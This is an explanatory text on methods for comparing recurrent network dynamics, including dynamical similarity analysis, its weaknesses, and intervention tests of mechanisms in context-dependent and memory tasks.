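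Two networks can have identical fixed points and still behave differently elsewhere. Consider activity that circles the origin at a constant speed while its distance r from the origin changes as

dr/dt = −r  or  dr/dt = −r(1 − r²)(4 − r²)/4

Both systems have a single fixed point, at the origin, with the same eigenvalues. All activity in the first system spirals into this point, but activity in the second that starts beyond r = 1 ends up circling at r = 2. Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) pointed out that linear approximations around fixed points don't describe the global dynamics, and compared networks using dynamical similarity analysis instead.

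### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, to compare how activity changes over time and not just the shapes that it traces out. It has four steps:

1. Record each network's activity over time.
2. Describe each moment by a longer list containing the current activity and the activity at several earlier steps, then keep the r leading singular components of these lists.
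3. Find the matrix that best predicts each reduced list from the one before. Call it D₁ for the first network and D₂ for the second.
4. Find the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices as similar as possible. The distance is the remaining difference:

distance = min over C of ‖D₁ − C D₂ Cᵀ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The second step is there because a linear rule for the current activity alone can't describe, say, a network with two attractors. According to a theory that Koopman published in 1931, nonlinear dynamics become linear when enough functions of the state describe them, and past activity supplies an approximation to such functions. The fourth step allows for two networks that run the same dynamics along different directions.

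Suppose D₁ has 0.99 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If D₂ has the same numbers in the opposite order, the distance is zero, because C can swap the two directions. If D₂ has 0.8 and 0.5, the distance is 0.19, and the longest memory time falls from about 100 steps to 4.5. Changing the 0.5 to 0.31 instead would give the same distance but hardly affect memory. Two networks can therefore be a small distance apart but have very different memory times.

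The fourth step is slow, partly because the original optimiser restores C to an exact rotation or reflection after each update. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) tests three faster optimisers. One penalises departures from a rotation, another searches only exact rotations, and the third, the Landing algorithm, allows small departures and gradually corrects them. The new method also chooses r automatically by discarding singular components small enough to be noise. It ran about 15 times faster than DSA in tests on simulated networks.

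Those networks had 100 to 250 units and a ring attractor. When Behrad and colleagues bent the ring of activity without changing the dynamics, the DSA distances stayed almost the same, while a purely geometric measure rose. When they turned the ring into a line by removing units, the DSA distances rose sharply and the geometric measure did not. A test of mechanism has to detect this kind of change in the dynamics. But on pairs of large matrices that differed only by a rotation, two of the fast optimisers often failed to find the true distance of zero, though the Landing algorithm did much better. A nonzero distance may therefore result from a failed optimisation, so researchers should repeat the search from several starting points.

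A distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses trajectories with shuffled time steps as its baseline, and rescales the result so that a full population compared with itself scores 1. Shuffling destroys all smooth movement, so almost any network that does the task should score better than this baseline. A stricter baseline is a reduced network with a rival mechanism. If that network is as close to the original as the proposed one is, the distance gives no reason to prefer either mechanism.

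### What similarity scores miss

Some fast scores compare only eigenvalues. These two matrices have the same ones:

```
D₁ = | 0.9   0  |      D₂ = | 0.9   2  |
     |  0   0.5 |           |  0   0.5 |
```

An eigenvalue score would not distinguish D₁ from D₂, even though a displacement of (0, 1) shrinks steadily under D₁ and grows to about three times its original length under D₂ before decaying. DSA detects the difference, giving a distance of at least 1.2. Behrad and colleagues found that DSA had the same advantage over eigenvalue comparison in a pair of nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues.

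The example also shows a weakness of DSA, because slanting one of the coordinate axes turns the first system exactly into the second. Whether they count as the same system depends on which changes of coordinates one allows. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, allow any one-to-one relabelling of states under which both systems follow the same rule. By that standard, neither a small nor a large DSA distance establishes whether two systems are the same. When Godara, Tay and Mattar distorted the coordinates of a system that decays to a fixed point, the rescaled DSA distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. They also described two systems that an infinite-dimensional version of C matches perfectly, but that no relabelling can match because they have different numbers of repeating sequences.

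Their alternative searches only among genuine relabellings, and its distance stayed below about 0.08 in the decay example. However, they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one, which a researcher would not normally know. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) aligns the two flows directly in state space. If the reduced network has one unit for each original unit, researchers need neither method. They can put both networks in the same state and compare their velocities, including at states that ordinary trials never reach.

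Inputs are another complication, because activity can follow a path that the input imposes rather than one the recurrent connections produce. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* separates these two contributions before comparing them. But Zhang and colleagues built two networks that select the relevant signal in different ways yet have identical activity in every unit, so no score that depends only on recorded activity can tell them apart.

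When researchers can't intervene, they can use noise instead, because each random deviation from the average trajectory acts as a small disturbance. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* applies this idea to the prefrontal cortex of macaques. The deviations died away, which suggested that inputs from other areas caused the strong rotation in the average activity during eye movements. A deliberate intervention also lets researchers choose the direction and size of the disturbance.

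### Planning an intervention

Researchers first have to find the part of the original network that corresponds to the part they disturb in the reduced one. This is easy with LINT, because unit i has the same role in both networks. The units of a hand-built network don't correspond to units in the original, so researchers have to estimate the direction that represents κ in the original, for example by regression. They should use separate trials for this estimate and for the test.

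Researchers should then write down which trials the network will do worse on, which wrong answers it will give, and which trials will stay the same. Predicting only that performance will fall hardly tests the proposed mechanism, because most kinds of damage reduce performance.

The usual control for silencing a group of units is to silence random groups of the same size. Groups matched for average activity and readout weight are better, since silencing quiet units would do little. If silencing the chosen group causes a larger selective loss than silencing any of 99 random groups, the chance of this happening by luck is one in a hundred. The control for a subspace should match its number of dimensions and its variance. Researchers should also check that the disturbed activity stays within its normal range, as Hawes and Nolan did when they clamped activity in their path-integration network.

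In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Barbosa, Proville and colleagues (2023) trained a rank-one network on the rat version of the context-dependent task and compared its populations with random groups of units. Two populations had much more context-dependent activity along the output direction than the random groups did, while a third did not. When they redrew the units' weights from each population's statistics, the network still worked with three populations but not with fewer. From the network, they also predicted that neurons in each of the two gating populations would fire less before the sound in the context where that population passes on its signal. Recordings from rat auditory cortex showed a similar population structure. This suggests the populations exist in the brain, but without an intervention it can't show that the rats need them.

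### LINT's inactivation experiment

Valente and colleagues tested a similar mechanism by fitting a rank-one network to a full-rank network trained on the context-dependent task, then silencing units in the full-rank network. Two of the rank-one network's three populations, here called A and B, had strong weights from the context cues, but they did not stand out in the full-rank network's weights.

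In the fitted network, silencing population A or B impaired performance in one context and left the other context largely unaffected. Valente and colleagues tested this prediction by silencing the same units in the original network, where each population again affected only its own context.

The prediction could easily have failed. The fitting procedure didn't use the original network's weights, and the same kind of prediction later failed for the four-cluster network of Kim and colleagues. General damage is also an unlikely explanation for the selective losses, because it should impair performance in both contexts. Silencing random groups of equal size would show how unusual such a selective loss is.

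Valente and colleagues conclude that the original network "relies on the identified computational mechanism". The experiment shows that the network depends on population A in one context and population B in the other. But the proposed mechanism is a change in the units' gains, and silencing a unit removes all of its effects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change in gain matters.

At least two rival mechanisms also predict that silencing either population would impair performance in one context. In the first, population A always passes on one signal and population B the other, with constant gain, and context blocks the irrelevant signal before it reaches them. The second is the rank-three design of Zhang and colleagues, in which two populations pass separate latent variables to the decision and context changes the selection vector. Valente and colleagues observed the predicted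 gain changes in the original network, which counts against the first mechanism, but they did not test whether those changes select the signal.

Swapping the gains would test this. In an artificial network, a researcher can replace each unit's response curve with a straight line through its usual operating point in the current context:

φ(x̄) + g(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the unit's average activation in that context and g is its gain. The researcher first checks that the network still does the task with the correct g, as it should if the straight line is a good enough approximation. The researcher then gives every unit in A and B the gain it has in the other context, without changing x̄ or the average firing rate. If the gains determine which signal the network uses, it should now use the wrong one. On trials where the two signals disagree, accuracy should fall towards zero, whereas silencing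 the population that carries the relevant signal should reduce it only to about 50 per cent. If context blocks the irrelevant signal earlier, swapping the gains should have little effect.

The gain swap would not rule out the rank-three design, because that design's populations also change their gains. To distinguish the two mechanisms, the researcher can force the same immediate change in firing rates in both contexts and measure the lasting shift along the line attractor. The shifts will be equal if context changes only the input direction, but if context changes the selection vector, the shift will be larger when the signal is relevant.

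### A small circuit inside a large network

Researchers can also intervene on connections instead of units, if they know which combination of connections implements the mechanism. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method for finding such combinations. It describes the activity y of the large network as

y ≈ Qc, with dc/dt = −c + f(Vc + Uu)

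where c contains the activities of a few nodes, V the connections between them, and U the weights from the inputs u. The function f is zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. Each column qᵢ of Q is the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to node i. These columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another. An optimiser fits the small circuit to the original's activity and its output together, so correct output is not an independent test here as it is with LINT.

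The original networks had 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units and performed the macaque version of the context-dependent task. The small circuit had eight nodes: two for context, two for the direction of motion, two for colour and two for the choice. In the main example, the circuit explained 96 per cent of the variance in held-out activity. Each motion and colour node excited the node for the choice it supported. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, so the irrelevant signal had little effect on the choice.

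To check that these connections existed in the original, Langdon and Engel used the relation

V ≈ QᵀWQ

The two sides of the relation had a correlation of 0.89, even though the fit had not used W, the original network's recurrent connectivity. The relation also gives a way to change one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. Adding δqᵢqⱼᵀ to W adds δ to the entry of QᵀWQ in row i, column j, and changes no other entry. A change to a single connection between nodes therefore becomes a small coordinated change to many of the original network's weights.

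They tested two such changes. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should let colour influence the choice when only motion matters. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node should make right choices less frequent when colour matters. The original network behaved as predicted in both cases. These results are stronger evidence about connections than silencing units can give, though adding a random outer product of the same size to W would be a useful control.

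A further experiment stimulated the original network with equal strength along two directions. One was the circuit's motion direction. The other was the direction that best predicted the motion signal according to a linear decoder, and the signal along it looked almost equally strong in both contexts. Stimulation along the circuit's direction shifted the network's choices towards one side, but stimulation along the decoder's direction had hardly any effect. A signal that is easy to decode may therefore have no influence on behaviour.

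Langdon and Engel also checked whether the inhibitory pattern came from the task alone. They shuffled the original network's responses between trial conditions and fitted new circuits to them. These circuits still did the task, but their connections matched the best fit to the real responses less closely than those of other fits to the real responses did. Across 200 trained networks, the fitted circuits fell into three groups that differed in how symmetrically they treated the signals, but all of them inhibited the irrelevant signal.

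They then applied the method to the macaque recordings that Valente and colleagues had used. The fitted circuit again inhibited the irrelevant signal, but its eight directions accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in one monkey and 7 per cent in the other. The monkeys' errors allowed a test without an intervention. If inhibition normally keeps the irrelevant signal out of the decision, it should be weaker when the monkeys answer wrongly on trials where the signals disagree. The irrelevant signal was less suppressed on those trials, in both contexts and both animals. This links the suppression to behaviour, but a lapse in attention might weaken the suppression and separately cause the error.

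### Whether inhibition and gain modulation conflict

The two accounts overlap, because inhibition is one way to lower a gain. Suppose a colour node responds to an input of 0.6 with 0.6. If the context node adds −1, the total input is −0.4 and the response is zero. Small changes in the colour signal no longer affect the node, so its gain has fallen from 1 to 0. In the network that Valente and colleagues studied, the cues also lowered gains, by moving units along the tanh curve.

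The accounts differ in how context reaches the units, but each can be right about the networks it describes. Valente and colleagues found that the context cues acted through their input weights. In Langdon and Engel's main fits, each input entered only at its own node, so context could reach the colour nodes only through recurrent connections. The context cue in their task also ended 200 milliseconds before the stimulus, so the network had to hold it in memory.

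The two mechanisms are rival explanations for the macaques, since both teams fitted recordings from the same two animals and neither could intervene in them. Valente and colleagues' rank-one fits also limited what they could find, because such fits can change only the input direction. Langdon and Engel found that their own networks used the selection vector mechanism from earlier work, which they say is a local linear description of their inhibitory circuit. A rank-one fit to those networks would miss that mechanism.

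In an artificial network trained with a cue that stays on, switching the cue off just before the stimulus could distinguish the two routes. A network that depends on the cue's direct input should then lose its ability to select the signal, while one that has stored the context in its recurrent activity should keep it.

### Which disturbances should matter

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* makes a more general prediction about interventions. In its main model, a rank-K network with firing rates r obeys

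dr/dt = −r + tanh(Σₚ m⁽ᵖ⁾κₚ + input), with κₚ = (1/N) n⁽ᵖ⁾ · r

If the firing rates are changed by δ, where δ is perpendicular to every n, no latent variable changes, so the tanh term stays the same and δ decays as e^(−t). Only the part of δ that overlaps with the K vectors n can have a lasting effect. Lasting effects should therefore be possible along only K directions, even if recorded activity varies along hundreds.

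A researcher could test this by pushing the original network's activity slightly in several hundred directions and recording how each push changes the output after the push has decayed. If the mechanism has rank K, the matrix of these effects should have rank at most K, apart from noise. A higher rank would mean that the reduced network lacks something the original uses. The path-integration network, which needed hundreds of weight components to correct its errors, might well fail this test.

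Because m sets a unit's tuning and n sets its influence, a unit can be closely tuned to a stored memory without affecting it. The researchers showed this by adding 100 units with nonzero entries in m and zero entries in n to a two-bit memory network. They also added random connections throughout, with about twice the spread of the structured ones. Disturbing the original units changed the memory as expected, but when the added units were disturbed, the memory did not change and the network soon returned to its previous state.

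They made a similar prediction about changes to m, which alter what each unit responds to. In the two-bit network, a strong change perpendicular to the vectors n left all four attractors in place, but a much milder change within the span of those vectors eliminated all four.

These results make it harder to plan interventions from a LINT fit, because recorded activity determines m much better than n. If silencing a predicted group of units has no effect, the fit may have the wrong entries of n for those units, even if its latent dynamics are right. Silencing only units whose entries in n are large in every repeated fit would reduce that risk.

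### A worked checklist

Imagine a trained network of 500 tanh units that must hold the sign of the last input pulse. A researcher claims that it stores the sign in two attractors with a saddle between them, as in the rank-one network with ρ = 2. A LINT fit has supplied m and n, which are nearly parallel, and the units of the two networks correspond one to one. Before testing the original, the researcher writes down these predictions, with time in multiples of the unit time constant:

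| Test | Prediction | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Give both networks pulses of height 1 and varying length | Both miss the same pulses, mostly those shorter than about 3 | The original misses different pulses |
| Search for fixed points without input | Attractors at κ ≈ ±1.9; a saddle at 0 with one unstable direction | A single fixed point or a row of slow points |
| Measure the velocity along m | +0.52 at κ = 1 and −1.01 at κ = 3 | Almost no movement at either point |
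| Push κ from 1.9 to 0.4 | κ returns to 1.9 | κ stays near 0.4 or falls to 0 |
| Push κ from 1.9 to −0.4 | κ moves to −1.9 and the answer reverses | κ returns to 1.9 |
| Push equally hard, perpendicular to m and n | The answer stays the same | The answer often reverses |
| Subtract 0.6 (1/N) m nᵀ from W | ρ falls to 0.8 and the memory fades | The memory survives |
| Subtract a random outer product of the same size | The memory survives | The memory fades here too |

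The researcher also has to decide in advance how large a mismatch to accept, because a trained network won't have entries of exactly ±1. A velocity of 0.45 instead of 0.52 at κ = 1 would be a reason to adjust ρ, but a velocity near zero would suggest slow memory without attractors.

The two weight changes need the most care. The activity may not determine all of the fitted n, but the undetermined part is perpendicular to the firing patterns of ordinary trials, so subtracting it has little effect at first. If the memory survives when ρ should have fallen to 0.8, the researcher should search the altered network for fixed points again. Two remaining attractors along m would mean that the fit had underestimated the feedback. Attractors along another direction would suggest a second way to store the sign.
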